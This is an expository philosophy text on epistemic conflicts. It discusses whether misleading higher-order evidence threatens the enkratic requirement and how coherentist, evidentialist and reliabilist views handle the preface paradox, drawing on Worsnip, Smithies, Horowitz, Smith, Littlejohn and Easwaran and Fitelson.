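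Worsnip argues that evidence can mislead about itself. The argument starts from the fact that Miss Marple's testimony bears more directly on what the clues support than on who did it. Even if an infallible oracle said that the evidence supports the vicar's guilt, his guilt would remain in some doubt, because evidence sometimes points to the wrong person. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that belief requires a probability of at least 0.9. After the testimony, it is 0.95 probable that the clues support the vicar's guilt to degree 0.92, and 0.05 probable that they support it only to degree 0.2. The probability that he did it is then 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.884. Mabel should believe that the clues support his guilt, but her evidence falls just short of justifying the belief that he is guilty.

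This is not yet a conflict, because Miss Marple spoke about the clues, while the enkratic requirement is about Mabel's total evidence, which now includes what Miss Marple said. If Mabel does the same calculation, she will see that her total evidence makes the vicar's guilt only 0.884 probable, and that she is right to suspend judgement. Worsnip needs a version in which she is misled about her total evidence. He expects that one exists, because nothing seems to ensure that the belief about the evidence and the belief about the vicar always become justified together.

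Skipper is less willing to grant this. He imagines a student, Sophie, who gives a faulty proof that a formula is not a tautology (a logical truth). Her classmates make the same mistake, and her usually competent professor tells them they are right. Skipper calls it naive to argue that her proof does not support her conclusion, that the testimony supports believing that it does, and that her total evidence therefore does both. This argument assumes that each part of her evidence supports the same things after she combines them. He proposes instead that higher-order evidence changes which conditional beliefs (beliefs about what is true if something else is) are rational.

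If Skipper is right, Mabel's evidence always supports both of her attitudes or neither. Worsnip asks what could explain this, given that one proposition is more probable than the other. The only explanation he can find is that evidence never supports akratic pairs because such pairs are irrational. The Guarantee Hypothesis would then be true, but it would no longer show that evidence explains coherence, because a coherence requirement would explain what evidence can support.

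### Mistakes about what rationality requires

Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, argues that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality". He calls this the Fixed Point Thesis. Applied to Mabel, the core of his argument is:

1. Suppose that rationality requires Mabel to suspend judgement, but permits her to believe that it forbids her to.
2. Any permissible state of mind that includes this belief must also include suspending judgement, because rationality requires that.
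3. In such a state, she suspends judgement while believing that she must not, which is akratic.
4. No akratic state of mind is permissible.
5. So rationality does not permit the belief.

Titelbaum extends the result from mistakes about what rationality requires in one's own situation to mistakes about what it requires in any situation. The extended result implies that no testimony could justify Jack, the logic student, in believing that he should not reason by modus ponens.

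This is hard to accept, because epistemologists have disagreed for decades about what rationality requires, and it seems too harsh to call everyone on the losing side irrational. Worsnip considers a related view, on which we have justification for believing truths about evidential support, and no testimony can defeat that justification. He calls the view "wild", since it would entitle us to complete certainty about some of the hardest questions in philosophy. He adds that it would not cover every case, because people can also be wrong about what their evidence includes. If a person's evidence is what she knows, as Williamson holds, she may have misleading reasons to think that she does not know something she does know, and she will not correct that mistake by reflecting on the nature of rationality.

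The argument also has a gap if dilemmas are possible. It shows that no permissible state of mind includes Mabel's belief. But if she is in a dilemma, no state of mind available to her is fully permissible, so the argument does not show that the belief is her mistake. Hughes (2018), in the talk *Dilemmism and the Fixed Point Thesis*, considered how epistemic dilemmas would affect arguments for the thesis. He has since written a chapter, "Against the Fixed-Point Thesis", for the 2026 volume edited by Schmidt and Grajner.

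### Limits on what evidence can support

Smithies, in *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence*, tries to derive the enkratic requirement from the nature of evidence. He thinks that evidence never supports akratic pairs for much the same reason that it never supports contradictions. He makes two assumptions:

- Truths about what a given body of evidence supports are necessary truths, like those of logic, and are certain whatever evidence a person has.
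- A person's evidence consists of facts about how things currently seem to her, and that evidence makes it certain what it includes.

Suppose that Mabel's evidence, including Miss Marple's testimony, makes it 0.3 probable that the vicar did it. The second assumption implies that it is certain that she has this evidence. The first implies that it is certain that such evidence makes his guilt 0.3 probable. So it is certain, on her evidence, that her evidence makes his guilt 0.3 probable. The testimony may affect how probable his guilt is, but it cannot justify a false belief about that probability.

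Smithies admits that it seems reasonable for Mabel to defer to Miss Marple. He explains this with the same distinction between ideal and non-ideal standards that he applies to the pilot. By the non-ideal standard, deferring to an expert may be a good policy for Mabel even if her evidence does not support what the expert says.

The ideal standard requires certainty about every logical truth and about exactly what one's evidence supports. Smithies accepts that this is extremely demanding and says that people can approach the ideal without reaching it. A more serious problem is that his explanation of coherence applies only to people who meet the ideal standard. The non-ideal standard sometimes requires people to depart from their evidence, so limits on what evidence supports cannot guarantee that their attitudes fit together. If an ordinary apprentice should still avoid akratic pairs, Smithies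 needs another explanation of why.

He has an answer to the charge that he has merely built coherence into evidence. His second assumption fits the common intuition that a demon's victim has the same evidence as you, which is a reason to accept it that doesn't depend on akrasia. But he needs both assumptions, and the first is harder to support independently.

Smithies also argues that coherence has no value apart from evidence. Three detectives have evidence that is neutral between murder and suicide. Amy suspends judgement. Beth believes it was murder. Carl believes it was murder and also believes it was suicide, although he knows it cannot be both. Beth seems to be doing better than Carl, even though neither follows the evidence. Defenders of separate coherence requirements can explain this by saying that Beth at least meets one of them. Smithies instead says that her way of reasoning would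 probably lead her to the right answer in an easier case. If her beliefs were consistent only by accident, he would no longer think she was doing better. This verdict is disputable, because Carl would still hold two beliefs that he knows cannot both be true, and Beth would not.

### Justification for each attitude but not for both

Silva proposed in 2017 that Mabel can have propositional justification for both of her attitudes but cannot have doxastic justification for both, meaning that she cannot hold them both in a justified way.

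Worsnip reconstructs the argument with an example about promises. Suppose you promised to meet a friend for lunch, and you go because you promised. But you think promises matter only because a tornado will strike anyone who breaks one. You act on a good reason, but you don't understand why it is good, so you are not responding to it properly. Likewise, if Mabel believes that her evidence does not permit her to suspend judgement, she cannot understand why it supports doing so. Even if she suspends judgement because the clues are weak, she is not responding to them properly.

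This explains why an akratic thinker seems irrational even if her evidence supports everything she thinks. But the explanation requires a demanding notion of doxastic justification. On Feldman and Conee's account, an attitude can be well-founded even if the person does not understand why her evidence supports it, so both of Mabel's attitudes could be well-founded.

Worsnip's main objection is that the proposal leaves Mabel in a different predicament. Her evidence supports neither believing that the vicar did it nor believing that he did not. If she accepts what her evidence supports about itself, she cannot justifiably suspend judgement either, so any attitude she takes towards the vicar's guilt will be unjustified, even without a coherence requirement.

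It may also seem odd that someone could have justification for a belief she could never justifiably hold. *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence and Rationality* defends a similar solution and replies that evidentialists must accept such cases anyway, because they arise even without higher-order evidence. But a reliabilist who follows Goldman cannot easily give this reply, because Goldman defines propositional justification by the justified beliefs that a person's available processes would produce.

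### Giving up the enkratic requirement

If Mabel's evidence supports both attitudes, an evidentialist can conclude that it is rational to hold both. Hughes lists Claire Field and Brian Weatherson among the philosophers who reject the enkratic requirement, and Lasonen-Aarnio rejects it too. They still have to explain why akratic pairs look irrational. Field treats compliance with the requirement as a fallible sign that a thinker is blameless. Lasonen-Aarnio says that akratic thinkers usually show bad dispositions, as pilots who ignore warnings do. Weatherson holds more generally that people should live up to the correct standards, and that living up to the standards they believe in matters much less.

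Worsnip objects that we cannot reject the requirement just because evidence can support an akratic pair. That would be a good reason only if following one's evidence were enough to be rational in every sense, which is the point in dispute. Smithies adds that giving up this one requirement would not remove the problem. An expert could wrongly testify that any combination of beliefs forbidden by a coherence requirement is true, for instance by telling you that some logical truth is false. Avoiding every such conflict this way would mean giving up coherence requirements altogether.

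Sophie Horowitz defends the enkratic requirement by arguing that akratic beliefs license bad reasoning. Suppose the nephew believes both that the butler did it and that his total evidence points to the nanny. He can infer that his evidence is misleading. Normally, a person needs a special reason to conclude this, such as learning that someone planted the clues, and the nephew has none. After a run of such cases, he could also conclude, like Aisha with her twenty puzzles, that he has a gift for reaching truths that his evidence does not support. He should also be willing to bet heavily on the butler's guilt, while thinking that his evidence favours the opposite bet.

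This is a strong argument against the nephew's pair of beliefs, and anyone who thinks both are rational has to say which step of the reasoning is mistaken. It is less effective against Mabel. She suspends judgement about whether the vicar did it, so she cannot use his guilt or innocence as a premise, and she has no basis for concluding that her evidence is misleading. She seems to go wrong by failing to draw a conclusion she thinks she should draw.

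### The dartboard

Horowitz also discusses an apparent counterexample to the enkratic requirement. A woman looks at a dart on a distant board marked out in squares, and she can see only roughly where it is. Wherever the dart lands, her evidence leaves five squares equally likely, the one it is in and the four directly above, below, left and right of it. She knows that her eyesight works this way.

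The dart is in fact in a square we can call the centre. Let "Ring" be the proposition that it is in one of the four squares around the centre. Ring is true in four of her five possibilities, so she should be 0.8 confident of it.

But suppose that the dart were in the square above the centre. Her evidence would then leave open that square, the centre, and three squares further out. Only one of these five, the square above the centre, is part of Ring, so her evidence would support Ring only to 0.2. The same is true of the other three squares in Ring. Her position is therefore:

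| Where the dart may be | Her credence | Is Ring true? | How far her evidence would support Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre | 0.2 | No | 0.8 |
| One of the four squares around it | 0.8 | Yes | 0.2 |

She is 0.8 confident of Ring, and 0.8 confident that her evidence supports it only to 0.2. The average degree of support she expects is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, far below her credence. She seems to have made no mistake, but if 0.8 is high enough for belief, she believes Ring and also believes that her evidence does not support it.

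Horowitz replies that the case is unusual because evidence about Ring tends to point away from the truth. Ring is true exactly when the woman's evidence makes it improbable, and she knows this. She therefore has good reason to think her evidence about Ring is misleading, while the nephew has no such reason in the case of the murder. On this view, the enkratic requirement applies only where people should expect their evidence to be a good guide to the truth. The restriction is reasonable because it follows from Horowitz's argument for the requirement, which was that akratic thinkers conclude without good reason that their evidence is misleading.

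The example also challenges Titelbaum's argument, which assumes that akratic states of mind are never permissible. It does not refute his thesis, because the woman may know everything about what rationality requires and be uncertain only about which evidence she has. Smithies has to deny that the case is possible, since he holds that her evidence makes it certain how the board looks to her. But people probably cannot always tell exactly how things look to them, especially when their eyesight is blurred.

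### Whether coherence comes first

Worsnip's 2018 solution, as Silva describes it, was to separate rationality from responding correctly to evidence. Rationality forbids Mabel's pair of attitudes, but a correct response to her evidence includes both, so she faces two different kinds of demand.

Silva objects that a similar puzzle arises within rationality. In an example from Daniel Whiting, a doctor, Martha, has a pill that would cure her patient, but all the medical reports indicate that it would kill him. It is rational for her to withhold the pill because of how the facts appear to her. Rational belief should likewise depend on apparent evidence. Watson's nephew knows about the video and about what Sherlock said, so both are part of his apparent evidence, and on some leading accounts they support the same akratic pair. Worsnip could avoid this by holding that something is apparent evidence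 for a belief only if it seems to the person to be good enough evidence for it. If the nephew thinks that his evidence does not support the butler's guilt, he may be unable to see the video as good evidence of it.

In 2018, Worsnip thought there was no answer to which demand Mabel should meet. In his later paper, he argues that she should satisfy the enkratic requirement, because she has an excuse for failing to follow her evidence but not for being incoherent. He gives two arguments for this.

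The first is that she cannot know what her evidence requires. To know that she is in this situation, she would have to know that her evidence does not support the vicar's guilt. But her evidence supports believing that it does, and nobody can know something when their evidence supports the opposite. She can know, however, that it is incoherent to suspend judgement while thinking that she should not.

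The second argument uses Silva's point that the detective cannot suspend judgement as a proper response to her evidence. Worsnip thinks that someone who cannot meet a demand in the right way has an excuse for not meeting it. So she has an excuse for not suspending judgement, but none for rejecting the claim that her evidence supports the vicar's guilt, since her evidence supports that claim. To become coherent, she should therefore keep believing that her evidence supports his guilt, and also believe that he did it.

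On this view, Mabel is in a conflict but not a strict dilemma. (Worsnip does not think the same arguments work for the author whose beliefs cannot all be true.) But the view requires her to believe that a man is a murderer when her evidence does not support it. An evidentialist may reasonably think that this is a worse fault than incoherence, even if she has an excellent excuse.

The first argument also makes the priority of coherence depend on what else Mabel has heard. Suppose a distinguished epistemologist convinces her, on good but misleading grounds, that the enkratic requirement is not genuine. By Worsnip's own principle, she can no longer know that it applies to her, so she has an excuse for breaking it too, and the argument gives her no reason to put coherence first.

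### What coherentism gains and what it owes

If the Guarantee Hypothesis is false, following one's evidence does not ensure coherence. That helps coherentists, who already treat coherence as important in its own right. Evidentialists can accept a separate enkratic requirement, but their theory of justification does not explain it.

BonJour's theory does better. The nephew's two beliefs meet BonJour's first criterion, logical consistency, since the butler may be guilty whatever the nephew's evidence supports. But BonJour also requires a believer to have some grasp that her beliefs are likely to be true, and it is hard to see how the nephew could have this while thinking that his evidence points elsewhere. BonJour's criteria do not cover Mabel's failing, because they apply to beliefs and she has none about the vicar's guilt. She does, however, fall short, at least by her own view of her reasons,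 of his ideal of a responsible thinker, who believes everything she has good reason to regard as true.

This does not show that coherence is what makes beliefs justified. In *When Things Fail to Fit Together*, Fogal discusses two brothers, Tom and Tim, who each believe that they are Superman and that Superman can fly. Tom also believes that he cannot fly, so his beliefs are inconsistent. Tim concludes that he can fly, so his beliefs support one another and are coherent in the positive sense that matters to coherentists. Tim is deluded, but he still satisfies the enkratic requirement if he also thinks that his evidence supports all of these beliefs.

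BonJour could reply that Tim's delusion will not survive his first attempt to fly, since his beliefs must stay coherent over the long run while he keeps forming beliefs from observation. Feldman's case of Magic Feldman, which Smithies uses against theories based only on coherence, is harder. Magic Feldman has the experiences of Richard Feldman, a philosophy professor, and the beliefs of the basketball player Magic Johnson. He may believe that his senses are reliable and that he has just scored, while experiencing a seminar room. His beliefs cohere with one another but not with what he sees and hears. A coherentist has to explain why he is unjustified without letting experience justify beliefs directly, since that would abandon the view that justification comes from coherence among beliefs.

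### The reliabilist verdict

According to simple reliabilism, both of the nephew's beliefs are justified, even though one is false, because he formed each of them reliably. He used vision and simple inference, which are reliable, to conclude from a clear video that the butler did it. He then took an excellent detective's word that his evidence does not support this conclusion, and trusting excellent detectives on such matters is reliable too. The poor fit between the two beliefs matters only if it affects how reliably he formed one of them.

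Goldman's clause about defeat might change the verdict. The nephew could have reasoned from Sherlock's reputation and his own poor record, and might then have given up his belief about the butler. If that reasoning was reliable and available to him, the belief is defeated and the pair is no longer justified. Whether the reasoning was reliable depends on how we describe the process, as with Aisha.

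The clause cannot do the same for Mabel, because it covers only when a belief loses its justification, and she has suspended judgement about the vicar. Goldman's principles don't prohibit that, and her belief about her evidence comes from a reliable source. A reliabilist can add the enkratic requirement to the theory, perhaps because people who ignore their own assessments of evidence tend to make more mistakes. But that would be a reason to avoid the habit, and it would not show that Mabel's attitudes are unjustified on this occasion. Without the added requirement, reliabilism avoids the conflict only because it permits her to hold both attitudes.

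## An author who believes each claim in her book and that one is false

In 1965 the logician David Makinson described a clash of beliefs that, unlike Mabel's, arises without anyone being misled about their evidence. An author has carefully researched her book and believes every claim in it. She also knows that even carefully researched long books nearly always contain errors, so she writes in the preface that at least one of her claims is false. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true, because if every claim in the book is true, the statement in the preface is false. Philosophers call this the *preface paradox*.

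Suppose the book makes 300 claims, each 0.99 probable on her evidence and independent of the others. The probability that all 300 are true is then 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so the probability that at least one is false is about 0.951. If a probability of 0.95 is enough for belief, her evidence supports believing each claim and also believing that at least one is false. These 301 beliefs cannot all be true.

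With a higher threshold, the same problem arises in a longer book. At a threshold of 0.99, for example, 459 such claims are enough. A threshold of 1 would avoid the problem, but Siscoe objects in *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes* that people are certain of very little and reasonably believe a great deal more.

Worsnip points out that the author's problem arises for anyone who has a fair number of beliefs that are less than certain and somewhat independent of one another.

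### Coherentism and the whole system

Logical consistency is BonJour's first condition for coherence, and the author's beliefs fail it. The condition applies to her whole system of beliefs, so on a strict reading of the theory she isn't justified in believing anything, even that she owns a desk. The same is true of anyone who thinks that at least one of their other beliefs is false, as most sensible people do.

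Richard Foley argued in *Justified Inconsistent Beliefs* (1979) that inconsistent beliefs can be justified. The argument comes to this:

1. Evidence can justify a belief without making it certain.
2. So evidence can justify each of a large number of beliefs, and also justify the belief that they are not all true.
3. Those beliefs are inconsistent.
4. So justification does not require consistency, and any coherence theory that requires it is mistaken.

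Philosophers often run the same argument with a lottery. In a fair draw with 1,000 tickets, the probability that any given ticket has lost is 0.999, although one of them has won. This example is less convincing than the preface because many philosophers deny that the odds alone justify believing that a particular ticket has lost, whereas the author has researched each of her claims.

A coherentist can resist the second step by saying that the author should believe that her book very probably contains an error, but should not believe outright that it does. The author's beliefs would then be consistent, and the coherentist can explain that the outright belief is unjustified because it would make her system of beliefs incoherent. But some authors do hold the outright belief, and BonJour's condition then counts against all their beliefs, including those unrelated to their books.

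In a note to his 1985 book, BonJour allowed that making consistency an absolute condition might be an oversimplification. He mentioned the preface paradox but did not pursue it there. Dividing the author's beliefs into separate systems, as coherentists sometimes do with contradictions in remote subjects, would be arbitrary here because the preface statement is about the claims in the book. In a 2012 paper that offers a solution to one version of the problem, Jonathan Kvanvig called justified inconsistent beliefs the most pressing difficulty for coherentism.

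It is also unclear why a coherentist should insist on consistency. BonJour valued coherence as a sign of truth. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield attacked this connection in *What Price Coherence?* (1994) with an example like this one. A detective has good evidence that a suspect was at the scene of a crime and good evidence that he was far away. She then comes to believe he has an identical twin, which explains the conflicting reports and makes her beliefs more coherent. But she now has one more belief that might be false, so her beliefs are less likely to be all true. If, say, the original beliefs had a 0.8 chance of all being true, and the twin's existence is 0.9 probable given those beliefs, the larger set has a 0.72 chance of being all true.

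Trenton Merricks replied in 1995 that a coherentist should care about how likely each belief is to be true, not how likely they are to all be true. Learning about the twin might raise the first probability while lowering the second. The reply is fair, but it removes the best reason for requiring consistency, because if only the probability of each belief matters, the author's inconsistency does no harm. Her 301 beliefs cannot all be true, yet each is at least 0.95 probable.

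Judging coherence by its effect on single beliefs raises another problem. A coherentist may want to say that two witnesses who agree can support a claim even though neither would support it alone. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* proves that, in such a case, the claim would also be supported if neither witness made it.

### Consistency and closure

An evidentialist who thinks that high probability is enough for belief can accept all 301 of the author's beliefs. Her evidence supports each of them. It does not support their conjunction, the single proposition that all 300 claims are true, so she should not believe that. There is no conflict here unless we add a requirement of coherence, and there are two that we might add:

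- *Consistency*: do not hold a set of beliefs that cannot all be true.
- *Closure*: do not hold a set of beliefs without also believing whatever they entail.

Worsnip keeps the first and rejects the second. If the author keeps all 300 beliefs, closure requires her to believe their conjunction. But if her credences obey the laws of probability, she is only about 5 per cent confident of the conjunction, and it is incoherent to believe something while thinking it far more likely to be false than true. She could satisfy closure by giving up some of the 300 beliefs. But they are ordinary beliefs, and if closure required people to give up beliefs like these, they would have hardly any left that fall short of certainty.

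This argument does not count against consistency. The author can be consistent by not believing that her book contains an error, even while she is 95 per cent confident that it does. She may then be failing to follow her evidence, but Worsnip sees nothing incoherent in that. Closure therefore conflicts with other requirements of coherence, whereas consistency conflicts at most with the evidence.

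We could limit both requirements to entailments and inconsistencies that a person notices. Sharon Ryan defended a limit of this kind in her dissertation, *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991), arguing that a person can rationally hold inconsistent beliefs unless she knows that they are inconsistent. This would excuse Frege, who did not know that his system contained a contradiction, but not the author, who can see that her beliefs cannot all be true.

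Many evidentialists would reject the consistency requirement. In *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), Christensen used the preface case to argue against it. Worsnip objects that rejecting the requirement assumes that rationality consists only in following one's evidence, and he makes the same objection to giving up the enkratic requirement. The objection is correct, but it barely affects Feldman and Conee, because they are defining justification. They can say that all 301 beliefs are justified and leave open whether the author has some other fault.

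If consistency is a genuine requirement, whether the author is in a conflict depends on what her evidence implies about the statement in the preface:

- If it requires her to believe the statement, and also requires her to believe each claim in the book, she is in a conflict.
- If it only permits her to believe the statement, she can avoid the conflict by suspending judgement. But her evidence still permits every belief in an inconsistent set, so the Guarantee Hypothesis is false.
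- If it forbids her to believe the statement, we need to know why, since the statement is 0.951 probable.

As with Mabel, Worsnip can explain the last possibility only by supposing that coherence limits what evidence can support. He also considers the suggestion that her evidence for the statement is merely statistical, like the odds in a lottery. He replies that it is the same evidence she has for the claims themselves. It makes each claim highly probable but leaves each a little uncertain, so it also makes an error somewhere highly probable.

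### Whether justification needs more than high probability

Smith gives another explanation in *Is it ever rational to hold inconsistent beliefs?* On his "normic" theory, roughly, a person has justification to believe p if and only if p is true in all the most normal situations in which she would have her evidence. The author has checked every claim, so an error in any of them would be abnormal. There are therefore no errors in the most normal situations, and she has no justification for believing that there are any. On this theory, justified beliefs are always consistent, because there is some possible situation in which they are all true.

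Smith supports this verdict by imagining a reviewer who writes that the book contains errors, but whose only grounds are that it is long and ambitious. Such a review would be out of line. The reviewer could fairly say that errors are likely, but he should find some before saying that there are errors. Smith thinks the same standard applies to the author, who has even better evidence for her claims than the reviewer does. The comparison has some force, but the review may seem unfair for another reason. As Smith notes, readers would naturally assume that the reviewer had evidence against particular claims, so the review could mislead them even if the reviewer's private belief is reasonable.

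The reply is less convincing when somebody testifies that there is an error. In *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, Littlejohn (2024) imagines that each of your friends writes an interesting fact in your visitors' book, and the last friend writes that an earlier entry is mistaken. Littlejohn thinks you may believe every entry. It would be dogmatic to reject the last entry after accepting all the others, arbitrary to reject only some of the earlier ones, and much too sceptical to reject the whole book. You can't be expected to reject just the false entry, because you don't know which it is.

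Smith finds cases like the following more persuasive than the original preface. Anita answers 100 general knowledge questions, believes all her answers, and learns from the quizmaster that exactly one is wrong. It seems best for her to keep all her beliefs until she finds out which answer is wrong. But the normic theory implies that at least one of those beliefs is no longer justified, and that none of them are if her answers are independent and equally well supported.

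That result is surprising, because the quizmaster's news may make every answer more probable. Suppose that each answer was 0.95 probable beforehand, so that Anita should have expected about five mistakes. If there is only one, and it is equally likely to be any of the answers, each answer is now 0.99 probable. The normic theory implies that the same news has removed her justification for every answer.

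Smith responds by distinguishing justified beliefs from rational ones. In his puzzle, one of two men always tells the truth and the other always lies. Anita believes, on a friend's word, that the man on the right is the truth-teller. Someone asks that man whether the other would claim to be the truth-teller, and he answers "No". Only the liar could give that answer, so Anita's belief loses its justification as soon as she hears it. But she needs time to work this out, and in the meantime it is more rational to keep the belief than to drop it on a hunch.

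He thinks the quiz is similar. Anita can't readily tell which answers have lost their justification. If she keeps them all, she holds some unjustified beliefs, but if she drops all of them or a random selection, she gives up beliefs without good reason. Smith calls this an epistemic dilemma, but he thinks keeping the beliefs is rational, at least as a stopgap while she looks for the mistake. He adds that Anita can know she is in this dilemma, unlike the thieves with the forged Brueghel, who can't know that their belief is false while their evidence still supports it.

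The normic theory therefore avoids a conflict between evidence and consistency but creates one between giving up unjustified beliefs and not giving up beliefs for bad reasons. Smith accepts that if Anita correctly worked out that her answers were independent and equally well supported, she ought to give them all up, though he thinks it very unlikely that she could finish before getting new evidence. Awkwardly, she would then have to stop believing that Sacramento is the capital of California because she had learned that 99 of her 100 answers were right.

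A theory can also demand more than high probability without guaranteeing consistency. Littlejohn compares two kinds of evidence that your uncle Vic attacked a prison guard. In one case, your aunt writes that she saw him do it. In the other, you know only that Vic was one of many prisoners in the yard and that all but one joined the attack. The second may make his guilt more probable than the first, but most philosophers think it would be unreasonable to blame him on the odds alone. Littlejohn concludes that high probability isn't enough to justify an important kind of belief.

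Julien Dutant and Littlejohn have proposed that it is rational to believe p if and only if it is highly probable that one is in a position to know p. The odds do not put you in a position to know that Vic is guilty, but you may well be in a position to know that a friend's entry in the visitors' book is true. Their theory therefore rules out belief based on bare odds while allowing some inconsistent beliefs. Smith replies that what the theory implies about the quiz depends on disputed assumptions about knowledge. Some philosophers hold that Anita knows an answer only if she would not have believed it had it been false. If they are right, she knows none of her answers after hearing from the quizmaster, because she would have gone on believing whichever one was wrong.

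### Reliable steps to an unlikely conclusion

A reliabilist might expect to have no trouble with the author, because reliabilism does not require consistency. But Goldman's rule for inference justifies too much:

1. Reliable research led the author to each of her 300 beliefs about the subject of her book, so they are all justified.
2. Combining beliefs into a conjunction never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so its conditional reliability is 100 per cent.
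3. So if she infers that all 300 claims are true, that belief is justified, although its probability is only 0.049.
4. She also infers from the record of similar books that hers contains an error. This inference is conditionally reliable and starts from justified beliefs.
5. So her belief that at least one claim is false is justified too.

This is worse than the evidentialist's result. The evidentialist approves a large set of beliefs that are each probable but cannot all be true, whereas the reliabilist approves both a proposition and its negation. If the author combines these two beliefs, the same rule appears to justify her in believing a contradiction.

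The trouble arises because conditional reliability covers only cases in which the premises are true. Each of the author's premises has a small risk of error, and the measure does not reflect how these risks add up.

Goldman's clause about defeat offers one possible solution. The author could have reasoned from the record of similar books, and if that would have led her to give up the conjunction, her belief in it loses its justification. But she could also have reasoned from her 300 claims to their conjunction, and if that would have led her to withdraw the preface, her belief in the preface loses its justification. The verdict then depends on her temperament, since a modest author would be justified in admitting to errors and a vain one might not be.

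A better repair is to ask how often an inference leads to the truth when its premises are *justified*, instead of when they are true. If each premise is 0.99 probable, combining two of them gives a true conclusion 98 per cent of the time, which may be good enough. Combining 300 does so only about 5 per cent of the time. But the reliabilist has to apply this test to the whole chain of reasoning. Suppose the author starts with two claims and adds the others one at a time. If each step only has to be reliable given that the belief before it was justified, every step may pass and she will still reach the conjunction of all 300.

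The two tests in *Reliabilism and Defeat* avoid this difficulty. Authors who know how often long books contain errors, and still believe that theirs contains none, are nearly always wrong. The author's belief in the conjunction therefore fails the test that compares people in a similar state of mind, however she reached it. Each of her 300 beliefs can pass, and so can the belief in her preface that one of them is false. A reliabilist who accepts this counts the same 301 beliefs as justified as the evidentialist does, and also faces no conflict unless she adopts the consistency requirement.

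### Easwaran and Fitelson's replacement for consistency

In *Accuracy, Coherence, and Evidence* (2015), Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson propose a weaker requirement. A set of beliefs is acceptable only if some assignment of probabilities that obeys the laws of probability makes every belief in the set more likely than not. Any consistent set passes, because we can assign a probability of 1 to a situation in which all the beliefs are true. A set also passes if the evidence makes each belief in it more likely than not, as it does for the author's 301 beliefs.

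The argument for the requirement is about accuracy. When a person judges each proposition on a fixed list to be true or false, her judgements are *dominated* if some other set of judgements on the same list would never contain more errors and would sometimes contain fewer. No set that meets the requirement is dominated.

A book with only three claims, A, B and C, shows why. Its author believes all three and also believes that one of them is false. For simplicity, at most one claim can be false. The probability that there is no error is 0.1, and each claim has a 0.3 probability of being the false one. Each claim therefore has a 0.7 probability of being true, and the statement in the preface that one is false has a 0.9 probability, so her four beliefs meet the requirement. The table compares her errors with those of two consistent rivals. One accepts all three claims and denies that there is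 an error. The other rejects A but otherwise agrees with her.

| False claim | Probability | Author's errors | Errors if she denies the preface | Errors if she rejects A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Each rival does better than the author in one situation and worse in the other three. The same reasoning applies to every rival:

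1. A rival must reverse at least one of her four judgements.
2. Each of her judgements has less than an even chance of being wrong, so reversing it gives a judgement with more than an even chance of being wrong.
3. So every rival has a higher average number of errors than she does.
4. If a rival never made more errors than she does in any situation, its average could not be higher than hers.
5. So every rival makes more errors than she does in at least one situation.

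The proof does not depend on the number of beliefs, so it also covers the 301.

The requirement still forbids some inconsistent beliefs. Suppose that exactly one of three suspects is guilty, and a detective believes of each that he is guilty. She makes two errors whichever suspect is guilty, but would make only one if she judged all three innocent. No assignment of probabilities makes each suspect more likely than not to be guilty, because the three probabilities add up to 1.

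However, counting errors does not explain everything the requirement forbids. A person who believes both p and not-p always makes exactly one error, and no rival set of judgements dominates hers. Siscoe describes a way of scoring beliefs that fills this gap, in which a true belief gains some points, a false belief loses more, and suspending judgement scores zero. The person with contradictory beliefs then always has a negative score, so she would always do better to suspend judgement on both.

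This kind of scoring also gives a reason for a higher threshold. If a true belief gains 1 point and a false one loses 19, believing something has a positive expected score only if its probability is above 0.95. The author's belief in each claim has an expected score of 0.8. Her belief that at least one claim is false scores about 0.02, barely better than suspending judgement. Believing the conjunction of her claims has an expected score of about −18. On these figures, she should hold all 301 beliefs but not believe the conjunction.

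### Whether this dissolves the conflict

If the purpose of coherence is accuracy, Easwaran and Fitelson's proposal removes the conflict, because anyone who follows her evidence will meet their requirement. Consistency also protects poorly against error. Daoust (2020) observes that a consistent system of beliefs can be entirely false. If the author stopped believing the preface, her beliefs would be consistent, but the chance that all 300 claims are true would still be only 0.049.

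Worsnip does not think coherence requirements need a justification of this kind. On his view, they require a person's attitudes to make sense together, whether or not this helps her reach the truth. He considers logical inconsistency perhaps the clearest example of incoherence. For anyone who agrees, the new requirement addresses a different question, since it explains why the author's beliefs are accurate enough but not whether it makes sense to assert 300 things and add that one of them is false.

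Whether it does make sense is hard to settle by intuition. Unlike someone who believes p and not-p, the author does not both accept and reject any single claim. She knows that she has made a mistake somewhere, and she has no better way to avoid it than to keep trusting her research. This seems a reasonable state of mind, and it is more informative than suspending judgement about the whole book. The case for banning all inconsistency is therefore weak, although there is a good case against inconsistencies that a person could easily trace and correct.

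A coherentist could replace BonJour's first condition with Easwaran and Fitelson's requirement. One known error would then no longer deprive the author of all her justified beliefs, and the coherentist could still use BonJour's other criteria to assess how well the author's beliefs support one another. But the coherentist would have to accept that a system of beliefs can be coherent even when the believer knows it contains a falsehood. If the coherentist accepts this because each belief is probable enough, she must also explain why probability alone does not justify the beliefs.

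### A conflict without an excuse

Those who keep the consistency requirement and think that the evidence requires all 301 beliefs must say what the author should do. Worsnip puts coherence first in Mabel's case, but he finds that the author has neither of Mabel's excuses for not following the evidence. The author can work out that each claim is highly probable and that the book very probably contains an error. If high probability requires belief, she can know that her evidence requires inconsistent beliefs and that coherence forbids them.

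She also seems able to hold each belief for the right reason. She can believe each claim because of her research, and believe that there is an error because of what she knows about the risk of error. Worsnip thinks it would take a lot of work to show that believing the 300 claims prevents her from properly believing that one is false. Without such an argument, he sees no way to rank the two requirements, so the author would be in a strict dilemma.

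Since nearly everyone is in her position, nearly everyone would be in a strict dilemma all the time. Worsnip finds this hard to accept. It goes further than saying that unusual circumstances can force a person to be irrational, because it implies that anyone with enough uncertain beliefs is bound to be. Some philosophers take the preface as a reason to revise the logic of "ought". Worsnip is tempted to say instead that the author's evidence permits but does not require her to believe the statement in the preface. She can then meet every requirement by suspending judgement on whether her book contains an error. But he wonders whether it is legitimate to adopt this view only because the alternative is unwelcome.

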